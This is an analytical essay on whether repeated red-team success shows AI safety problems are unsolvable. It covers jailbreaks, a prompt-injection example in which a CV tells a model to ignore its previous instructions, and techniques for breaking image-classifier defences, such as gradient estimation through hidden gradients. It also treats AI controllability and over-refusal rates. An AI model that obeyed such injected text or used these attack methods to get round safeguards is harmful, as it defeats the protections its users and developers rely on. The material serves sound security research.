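# Can persistent red team success show that a safety problem is fundamentally unsolvable?

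## What it means to call a safety problem unsolvable

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before real attackers do. The attackers, known as a red team, may be people or programs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI red teams often search for inputs that make a model behave in ways its developer does not want. They usually target a defence, which is any measure meant to stop an attack, such as training a model to refuse, a filter that screens messages before they reach the model, or a limit on what the whole system can access. A safeguard is a defence that limits what users can get a deployed model to do.

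Researchers have been breaking AI defences for more than a decade. Some people take this as a sign that the underlying problem has no solution, while others think the field is young and has not yet found the right defence. They can easily misunderstand each other, because people use "unsolvable" for claims of very different strength and "solved" for several different outcomes.

### The attacks and the attackers

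Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Someone might make each pixel in a photograph of a cat a shade lighter or darker, so that a person still sees a cat but the program labels it a toaster. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against such inputs, notes that small changes can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

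Large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, brought new kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and instructs it never to name a murderer. A reader asks who did it, and the chatbot refuses to say. The reader then asks for the murderer's letter of apology to the victim's family, and the chatbot writes one and signs it with the murderer's name.

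A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. One example, "Do Anything Now", circulated soon after ChatGPT launched. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, users could add its text to almost any question and get an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, sets a demanding standard for the term, under which the method must work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produce highly detailed answers. A jailbreak that meets this standard in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards.

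In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user's intent, from jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer.

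How hard any of this is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access can inspect the model's parameters and calculate how each change to an input would affect the output. A more limited attacker can only send inputs, but sees the numerical scores the model gives possible outputs. The most limited attacker sees only the final text, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

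For image classifiers, researchers can state the rest of the threat model exactly, for instance by capping how far each pixel may change. This is harder to do for language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that attacks on them pose problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve, partly because a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure. Researchers can't show that a safety goal is impossible to reach until they have defined it.

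Tests also differ in how hard the attacker tries. In a static attack, the attacker chooses the method in advance, without regard to the defence. For example, a tester might try fifty tricks that worked on last year's chatbots against the publisher's new one. A defence that passes this test may block only those known tricks. An adaptive attack targets the particular defence. A tester who notices that the chatbot refuses any message containing the word "murderer" might instead ask who is wearing handcuffs in the last chapter. Nasr and colleagues argue that worst-case robustness means holding up against the strongest attacker who adapts in this way.

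### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who looks at a successful attack and calls the problem unsolvable might have in mind any of the following:

1. An attack broke this system.
2. Attacks break every defence of this type.
3. No known defence works.
4. No defence can work under this threat model.
5. No defence can work under any threat model.

Each claim takes in more than the one above it, and the evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the next.

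A red team directly observes only that an attack broke this system. If the publisher's chatbot names the murderer, the transcript is enough to show that the attack worked. The claim that attacks break every defence of the same type also covers filters that no one has attacked. A red team can support this claim by breaking many such filters. It can even attack every published defence, but the result holds only until someone publishes a new one. The claims that no defence *can* work cover defences that do not exist yet, which a red team cannot attack.

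A successful red team shows that some attack defeats a particular defence. A problem is unsolvable under a threat model if, for every possible defence, some attack within that threat model succeeds. Showing this takes an argument that covers all possible defences. It could be a mathematical proof, such as the one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in June 2026, which concerns finite sets of guardrails. It could also be a reason drawn from how the technology works. For prompt injection, David C argues that a database can keep instructions and data apart, but an LLM only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it has no built-in boundary for a defence to enforce. He concludes that total mitigation may never come. Whether or not he is right, his argument depends little on how many systems red teams have broken.

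The claim that a problem is unsolvable under *any* threat model is almost certainly false if taken literally, because a threat model can be arbitrarily weak. An attacker who may not change any pixels, or who may send one message and never see the reply, poses little difficulty. People who make this claim presumably mean any realistic attacker, so they have to say which attackers are realistic. A defence might be impossible against someone with the model's parameters and unlimited computing power, but achievable against a member of the public with a chat window and a daily message limit. Most of the serious dispute is therefore about what is possible under a particular threat model.

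### What "solved" can mean

In the strictest sense, a problem is solved when no successful attack exists. Most pessimistic statements from developers deny only that a problem can be solved in this sense. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about a browser whose built-in AI agent can click and type for the user, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but adds that the company can keep making attacks harder and reduce the real-world risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks as "probably impossible".

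That points to a weaker meaning, on which a problem is solved when no one can find a successful attack with a realistic amount of money, time, skill and tries. Much of ordinary computer security relies on this standard. Nasr and colleagues observe that many real-world mechanisms stay secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of commodity processors could break it in 24 hours. Apostol Vassilev, who wrote the proof that NIST describes, also has the practical goal of making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have.

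In a third sense, a problem is solved when attacks sometimes succeed but do little harm. A jailbreak scores zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have. In the company's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

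Harm can also stay low because an attack yields only part of what the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of the first ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and the team offers the model only as an illustration.

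The three meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same safeguard. Suppose the publisher improves its chatbot until the safeguard fails, at random, once in a million tries. On the strictest meaning the problem remains unsolved, since successful attacks exist. Judged by cost, the safeguard succeeds against a reader who types one attempt a minute, because that reader would need a million minutes on average, or about eight years of full-time work. It fails against a rival publisher that writes a program to send attempts for a hundredth of a cent each, because the rival would get the name for about $100 on average. Judged by harm, the safeguard does well even against the rival, because only the ending of a novel leaks. If the same safeguard protected an assistant that could make bank transfers, one failure in a million could empty someone's account.

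The calculations also assume that those failures are random. If wording that worked once works every time, the first person to find it can post it online, and everyone who copies it will succeed on the first try. A failure rate therefore means little unless we know whether successful attacks can be repeated and how quickly the developer can block them.

### Why usefulness is part of the problem

A serious claim that a safety problem is unsolvable has to concern both safety and usefulness, because a system can block every jailbreak by refusing everything. If the publisher's chatbot answers each message with the same apology, no reader will ever learn the murderer's name from it. An email assistant that never opens an email cannot obey instructions hidden in one. The claim that no defence can work is therefore false for all of these problems if taken literally. The serious claim is that no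 defence can keep successful attacks below some level while the system still answers most harmless requests at an acceptable cost.

Developers have built systems that refuse a large share of requests. Sharma and colleagues gave red teamers a prototype that used classifiers, here meaning separate AI models that check the text going into and coming out of the main model. The team had tuned the prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team called this impractical. Among its requirements for a good defence were reasonable running costs, fast responses and few false alarms, as well as resistance to universal jailbreaks.

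The team later cut the 44% false alarm rate to about 1.74%, using better methods and rules of the same scope. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a successor that flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Refusal rates alone do not show how much protection a system gives, and red teamers had not specifically targeted the 1.74% version. Still, the drop makes it hard to treat a high rate of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, as proof that safety and usefulness cannot coexist.

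Whether a defence is useful enough also depends partly on whose requests are counted, because an average can hide large effects on some users. Sharma and colleagues found that a version of their safeguard covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points overall, but the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against jailbreaks, and accepts that this frustrates legitimate users. A programmer looking for bugs runs into such a safeguard repeatedly, while a student asking for help with an essay may never notice it.

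### What depends on the answer

Funding the search for a better defence makes sense if current defences are merely immature, meaning that a better one is possible under the same threat model and at acceptable cost. If no defence can work against the attackers a system will face, more funding for the same goal is wasted, and the remaining choice is whether and how to deploy the system. David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. CNAS lists milder restrictions for models with serious jailbreaks, such as limiting access to users with verified identities.

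If the problem is unsolvable only in the strictest sense, planning for breaches becomes part of normal operation, which means watching for attacks, limiting what a compromised system can do and recovering quickly. Research can continue alongside this work. NIST reports that Vassilev recommends such planning together with constant red teaming and regular updates.

Treating an immature defence as hopeless keeps useful systems off the market, and the opposite mistake leaves people exposed while they wait for a fix that will not come. Governments have already had to make this judgement under pressure. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

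## What repeated attack success proves by itself

Suppose a red team gets the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer, does the same to the next version, and then breaks every similar chatbot it can find. No number of these successes would prove that the problem is unsolvable, because the next defence could work.

In a few cases, a list of successful attacks does prove that no safe option exists. Suppose the publisher rents its chatbot from a company that offers three safety settings and allows no other changes. A red team that breaks all three has proved that none is safe. A single attack can also be enough if it uses something that every acceptable defence has to allow. If the publisher requires the chatbot to tell readers where each character is in the last chapter, asking who is in handcuffs will work against any chatbot that meets that requirement. Such proofs are rarely available in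 AI security, because researchers can keep combining training, filters and access limits in new ways, and they often disagree about what a useful system has to allow.

A safety problem is unsolvable if every defence is vulnerable to some attack, even if no single attack beats them all. If the publisher blocks requests for letters of apology, the pessimist predicts that some other trick will work, and the failure of the old trick does not count against that prediction.

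In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can fully control advanced AI, quotes a warning from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky writes that calling a challenge impossible means generalising about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample refutes the claim. He also distinguishes two uses of "impossible", one referring to a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the other meaning "I can't see any way to do that". He was writing about building a superhuman AI that stays friendly to people, but the distinction applies equally to jailbreaks. A long run of successful attacks may explain why nobody can see a way to stop them, but it does not prove that no way exists.

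### Testing cannot show that a defence works

One working defence would refute the claim that no defence can work, but it is hard to know that a defence works. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe insecurity but not security. If a burglar gets in, the owner knows that the lock was inadequate, but if nobody has got in so far, the lock may be good or no competent burglar may have tried it.

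Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, begins by noting that a prediction that something will happen, with no deadline, can come true but can never be proven false. For example, he had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a critic could still claim that someone would eventually guess it.

From this he concludes that no observation can refute a claim that some condition is necessary for security. Suppose a consultant tells the publisher that a chatbot can be secure only if it refuses every question about the last chapter. To prove the consultant wrong, the publisher would need a secure chatbot that answers such questions. The publisher can point to one that nobody has broken, but the consultant can reply that the attack has not come yet.

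If "solved" means that no successful attack exists, testing cannot refute the claim that no defence can work, because a defence that has survived so far may still be broken later. Nor can it refute the claim that some defence will work, because a later one may hold even if every defence tried so far has been broken.

Herley also describes how security advice can create an unsolvable problem. An organisation that never has grounds to drop a rule will keep adding rules until nobody can follow them all. Using a different password for every account limits the damage when one password leaks, but a person with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising π to 1,362 places. An AI developer that treated every suggested safeguard as essential could similarly end up with a system that refuses almost everything. It might then conclude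 that safety and usefulness are incompatible, when in fact some of its safeguards were unnecessary.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance what evidence would prove a claim wrong. Someone could claim that no chatbot that answers 95% of harmless questions can survive thirty days of attack by a thousand paid testers. A month of testing could prove this false. Limiting the attackers' resources makes the claim testable, but it means giving up the strictest meaning of "solved". The terms also have to be precise. Herley warns that a phrase such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is so vague that nobody can ever show that the condition was met.

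A mathematical proof can also show that a defence works, but only under assumptions about the attacker. Herley notes that a successful attack will expose a mistaken assumption that attackers *cannot* do something, but no observation will reveal a mistaken assumption that they *can*. This is also a reason to be cautious about impossibility theorems, because one that assumes attackers can do more than they really can could go uncorrected for a long time.

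### What a clean test result means

Testing does give some information about how often a defence fails. If a tester makes n random attempts and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the defence's failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were 3/n, the chance of n attempts without a success would be (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about 5% when n is large. If 3,000 random attempts on the publisher's chatbot all fail, its defence probably fails less than once in a thousand attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

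This limit holds only for the kind of attack the tester sampled. If the publisher drew its 3,000 test messages from ordinary readers' conversations, it has learned how often ordinary readers will get the murderer's name by accident, but very little about a reader who studies each refusal and plans the next message accordingly. That reader may find in an afternoon a wording that works every time. A clean test can therefore mislead as badly as a long list of failures, because it can make a problem look solved when the testers have only failed to try the attacks that work.

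### Learning from counterexamples

In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) draws on the philosophy of science to argue that testing is worthwhile even though no test can certify a defence. Karl Popper held that scientists improve their theories by trying to refute them, and Imre Lakatos argued that even mathematical theorems develop through proofs and counterexamples. Böhme proposes that security claims should develop in the same way. Researchers find a way past a defence, repair both the system and the method that was supposed to protect it, and then look for another way past it.

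Böhme argues that people have to assume that any sufficiently large piece of software contains flaws that attackers can exploit. He compares security tools to a fishing net, which is useful even though some fish will always slip through. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, Manfred Paul broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. His attacks led to repairs, so the exploits he used no longer work.

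Attacks can also reveal what a proof leaves out. In 2013, researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, keeps information confidential according to a stated policy. About four years later, an attack called Spectre showed that an attacker could infer secrets from tiny differences in how long a computer takes to run a program. The proof had not covered timing, and researchers now know that a claim of confidentiality has to include it.

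Böhme's method does not guarantee that the flaws will run out. If the publisher responds to the apology trick by blocking letters, a reader can ask for the murderer's diary. A repair that stops the chatbot from writing anything in the murderer's voice would block both requests. A long series of attacks is therefore compatible with steady progress or with none, depending on how much each repair covers.

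### Failures as evidence

A list of failures can make a conclusion more likely without proving it. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a problem is unsolvable, which means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If it is unsolvable, every new defence will fail. If it is solvable, each new defence has some chance q of succeeding, so the chance that n independent defences all fail is (1 − q)^n. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, then gives the new odds that the problem is unsolvable:

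posterior odds = prior odds / (1 − q)^n

The table shows the result for several values of q and n, always starting from 20%.

| Chance that each new defence succeeds, if the problem is solvable | Independent failures | Probability that the problem is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 24% |
| 5% | 20 | 41% |
| 5% | 100 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 5,100 | 98% |

These inputs are only illustrations, because nobody has measured q for jailbreaks or prompt injection. The result also depends on how probable someone initially thought it was that the problem is unsolvable. If q is 5%, twenty failures raise an initial probability of 5% to only 13%, and one of 50% to 74%.

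The number of *independent* failures can be much smaller than the number of broken defences. Suppose researchers build twenty filters, each of which searches messages for a different list of suspicious words. A request in innocent language will get past all of them, so once a red team has broken the first few, we should expect it to break the rest. If a hundred broken defences are variants of five ideas, and all the variants of an idea either work or fail together, they count as five failures, and the probability that the problem is unsolvable is 24% instead of 98%. The twelve language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would raise that probability from 20% to 32% if all twelve were independent, and by less if some shared a weakness. Breaking a new kind of defence therefore strengthens the case for unsolvability more than breaking another variant of an old one, which adds very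 little.

The other weakness is that it is hard to tell from failures whether a problem is impossible or just very hard. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) finds the same difficulty in a related argument from physics. Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because long searches have turned up no alternative. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, this failure does raise the probability that the theory fits all observations, past and future. A failed search is more likely if there are few alternatives to find, but also if the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and the failure may support the second explanation more strongly. The paper also does not count theories as different when they differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter. Variants of one defence should likewise not count as separate failures.

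The calculation can be extended to defences. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the problem is unsolvable, a 40% chance that it is fairly easy (each new defence has a 5% chance of succeeding), and a 40% chance that it is very hard (each has a 0.1% chance). After 100 independent failures, the probabilities are 35% for unsolvable, under 1% for fairly easy, and 64% for very hard. The failures have almost ruled out an easy solution, but "very hard" is still 1.8 times as likely as "unsolvable", compared with twice as likely at the start.

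How much repeated failure proves therefore depends heavily on how common very hard but solvable problems are. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests that they are rare, at least among precisely stated problems about algorithms. He says many such problems are impossible, and many of the others can be solved with a year of work, or with ten or a hundred years. He mentions factoring (finding the numbers that multiply together to give a larger one) as a problem that people have worked on for a very long time with only gradual improvement. If he is right, long failure on a precisely stated problem is stronger evidence that it is unsolvable than it first seems. If the starting probability of "very hard" is 5% instead of 40%, and the difference is added to "fairly easy", the same 100 failures raise the probability of "unsolvable"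 to 80%.

Christiano thinks messier problems are more likely to need a lot of work, and sometimes less likely to be impossible. Rohin Shah, who summarised the interview for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agrees with him about precisely stated problems but objects that the risk from advanced AI is not one of them, because nobody can yet define it without intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". Neither was discussing red teaming, but their distinction applies to it. Researchers can define the image-classifier problem much more exactly than the chatbot problem, so a hundred independent failures would be better evidence of impossibility for image classifiers than for chatbots.

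The searchers' track record also matters. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument of Dawid and colleagues is significant only if we assume implausible starting probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that those probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field. If researchers who usually find what they are looking for fail to find something, it may well not exist. Researchers who build defences for AI models have succeeded far less often, so their failures could easily reflect the difficulty of the problem or the state of their methods.

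### Which results become public

The calculation also assumes that the known failures are a fair sample, which they probably are not. A red team that breaks a defence has a result to publish, but one that fails may not report the attempt. Suppose red teams attack fifty defences and break thirty, then publish all thirty successes but only two of the twenty unsuccessful attempts. A reader of the published results would conclude that attacks broke 94% of the defences, when the true figure is 60%.

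Red teams also choose their targets, and a team with little time has good reason to pick a defence that looks weak. A weak defence would fail whether or not the problem is solvable, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether a strong one could succeed. In the formula, q for such a defence is close to zero.

Other incentives keep successful attacks out of the public record. A company that discovers a jailbreak in its own product may fix it quietly, and researchers who propose a defence have little reason to try their hardest to break it before publication. The public record could make defences look either worse or better than they are. A red team can avoid much of this bias by choosing which defences to attack before it knows which will break, and by reporting every result and the effort behind it.

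### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy argues that because nobody has found a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than any human, the burden of proof lies with those who say control is possible. His claims reach well beyond jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He added in a 2022 paper that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in solving it. He repeated the argument for a general audience in The Hill (*I'm an AI expert*, 2023).

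He also appeals to past failures, saying that every security system eventually fails and that if yours has not, "just wait longer". He predicts that every future safety mechanism will fall short too. Sympathetic writers add that two decades of research have not produced even an agreed path to a solution, and some compare the search for one to the search for perpetual motion.

The advice to wait longer sets no deadline, so it is the kind of unfalsifiable claim that Herley criticises. Yampolskiy quotes Herley's remark that no test can show a system to be secure and treats it as support for his own view, but Herley drew a very different lesson from it. Herley sees it as a weakness when no observation could refute a claim of insecurity, and he writes that unfalsifiable claims "attempt to evade or reverse the burden of proof".

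The lack of a proof that the control problem is solvable is also weaker evidence of unsolvability than it sounds. Yampolskiy reports that he could not find a single academic publication devoted to whether the problem is solvable. If hardly anyone has looked for a proof, we should expect not to have one, whether or not one exists. Engineers also don't usually wait for proof that something is possible before they try to build it. Yudkowsky lists flying machines and useful energy from nuclear reactions among the things people might have declared impossible, and engineers showed that both were possible by building them. Yampolskiy also argues from theoretical limits to how well people can predict, explain and verify what an AI system will do, but the strength of those arguments doesn't depend on whether red teams succeed.

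Yampolskiy's position is much stronger as advice about what to build and release. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* invokes the precautionary principle, which calls for proof that a new technology is safe before anyone deploys it. A SciTechDaily article on his book reports his conclusion that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. Someone could accept a version of this while believing that the problem is probably solvable. A 20% chance that no defence can work is no reason to stop looking for one, but it may be an excellent reason not to release a system that could kill many people if its defences failed.

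The amount of proof required should depend on how much harm a failure could do. The publisher does not need a formal proof of safety before it lets readers chat about detective novels. The proof should also be about the particular system to be released, because proving that control is possible in principle would not show that any given product is safe. Conversely, a developer might show that one limited system is safe without settling whether control is possible in general. Yampolskiy accepts this for simple cases. People can check every line of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he calls such a program fully controllable.

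## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

The longest experimental record of broken defences in AI security comes from image classifiers. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs that each show one of ten kinds of object, such as a cat, a horse or a truck. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, with three numbers giving the colour of each of its 1,024 pixels. In the most common test, the attacker has full access to the classifier and may change each number by at most 8.

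A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run the best attacks they have and count the images that the classifier still gets right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that the others missed.

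### Broken defences, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label attacked images correctly had failed, and several teams were trying to detect and reject those images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. Six worked much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

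One of the detectors was a classifier with an extra label for "adversarial". On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted both the classifier and its extra label, they succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger. The detector had learned to recognise the traces left by a particular attack, and an attacker who knew this could avoid leaving them.

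A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The designers all claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven worked by hiding information that attacks normally use, and the team broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

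That information is called the gradient. An attack program first computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. It then works out how the loss would change if each of the image's 3,072 numbers went up very slightly. These 3,072 rates of change make up the gradient. The program moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings back any number that has gone beyond the limit, and repeats:

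new image = clip(old image + α × sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" brings the image back within the permitted changes. After enough steps, the classifier usually gives a wrong answer.

A defence can stop this process without correcting any of the classifier's errors. Suppose it rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the classifier receives the image. Raising a value from 142 to 142.01 then makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the attack program has no direction to move in. A tester who sees the standard attack fail may report that the defence works. But raising the same value from 142 to 146 changes what the classifier receives from 140 to 150, and some combination of such changes may still turn the cat into a truck. The attacker can find that combination by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there. This gradient is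 slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

Athalye and colleagues found two other ways in which defences hid the gradient. Some passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. Others added randomness, so that a gradient calculated for one random choice was no use for the next. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had called an attack on all the random choices together "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero.

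Hidden gradients leave signs that a careful tester can notice. One sign is that an attacker with full access does worse than one with less, which should not happen because the first can ignore the extra information. One defence replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access. They also reported that an attacker with less access, using images designed to fool a different classifier, reduced accuracy to 67%. The attacker with full access had done worse, so something was wrong with the test. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

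In 2017, almost no papers that proposed defences tested them with adaptive attacks. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen recent defences they picked from leading conferences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of one defence had deliberately made the classifier's output change erratically in response to tiny changes in the image, which destroyed the gradient. They reported 50% robust accuracy for a version that was also trained on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16% by estimating the general slope from many nearby images.

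The team needed no new techniques for this, and called the problem with the earlier tests "methodological rather than technical". Many designers had reused an adaptive attack built for an older defence without changing it to suit their own.

These breaks are good evidence that the designers had tested their defences badly, but much weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Tramèr and colleagues chose only one defence for each idea and reported all the results, so they avoided some of the bias that comes from attacking easy targets or publishing only successes. But they found afterwards that some of the thirteen defences failed in similar ways and that most had added no robustness, so these failures are little evidence about stronger defences. The team also acknowledged that some of the underlying techniques might help if used properly.

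### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not hide the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove what their designers claimed for them. Both relied on *adversarial training*, which means attacking the classifier while it learns and training it to label the attacked images correctly. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had developed the better-known version, which looks for the classifier's parameters θ that solve

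min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The part in square brackets describes the attacker. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the loss L without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The rest describes the defender, who adjusts θ to minimise the average of these worst losses. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images step by step, updates the classifier and then attacks the new version. The defence therefore faces an adaptive attack throughout training, though the available computing power limits the attack's strength.

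Adversarial training has held up far better than the defences that hid gradients. Attacks by Athalye and colleagues left Mądry's CIFAR-10 classifier with 47% robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every classifier, now lists it at 44.04%. Years of work on stronger attacks have therefore lowered its robust accuracy by about three percentage points, whereas Tramèr and colleagues lowered that of the defence with the jumping output by nearly fifty.

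However, a typical version of the method uses ten attack steps for each training step, so training takes about nine times as much computation. The method also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with the best ordinary one, which labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. The robust classifiers scored 12 percentage points lower on average, and the ten most robust scored about 6 points lower. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand categories, the ten most robust scored 13 points lower, even though the attacker in that test could change each number in an image only half as much.

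The protection is also narrow. A classifier trained on small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance to other kinds of change, such as large changes to a few pixels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of adversarial training, and adds that the method scales poorly to larger models.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

RobustBench tracks defenders' progress on the standard test. The table gives the best robust accuracy published by the end of each year, along with the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

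| Year | Best robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Both columns rise together, so defenders have not gained robustness simply by giving up ordinary accuracy. They have instead needed larger networks and hundreds of millions of artificial training images. Progress has slowed, from 22 points in the first two years to 8 in the next four.

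The 2024 record still stands. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same classifier in first place in June 2026, and Bunzel noted a month later that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Defenders may have run out of ideas or moved on to language models.

A 2024 method that filters out small variations inside the network briefly seemed to beat the record, scoring 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard attacks. An adaptive attack then lowered its score to 73.10%, just below the record. The drop was small because the method builds on a classifier that was already robust.

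Larger corrections still happen. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" did well on the same standard attacks, and the changes needed to fool it looked meaningful to people, which researchers had taken as a sign of real robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that this defence was also hiding gradients. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) examined an effect in which networks seem to become robust late in training. On CIFAR-10 the effect appeared under a common attack, but stronger attacks left almost no robust accuracy.

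Some newer defences have done better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before the classifier receives it. One clearly seemed robust only because it hid its gradients, but the versions that reconstructed realistic images lost only a little accuracy under several adaptive attacks. Other teams will have to try to break these defences before anyone can be confident in that result.

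Independent testing may also come to require less human effort. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs careful individual study. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this claim by having AI systems try to break 46 published defences on their own.

### How far adversarial training can go

The team behind the current record also tried to predict where progress would stop. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the results. For training data of perfect quality, it is

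L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated from its experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow. E stays the same however much anyone spends, and the team calculated that it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

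Getting close to that limit would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record-holding classifier needed more than 10^21 operations, a little over a billionth as many. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that scaling up existing methods is impractical and that the field needs better algorithms and network designs.

This is evidence that a method has a limit, which is more informative than another badly tested defence. But it is a forecast extrapolated far beyond any experiment. It covers one family of networks and one set of images, and does not apply to different approaches such as randomised smoothing, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

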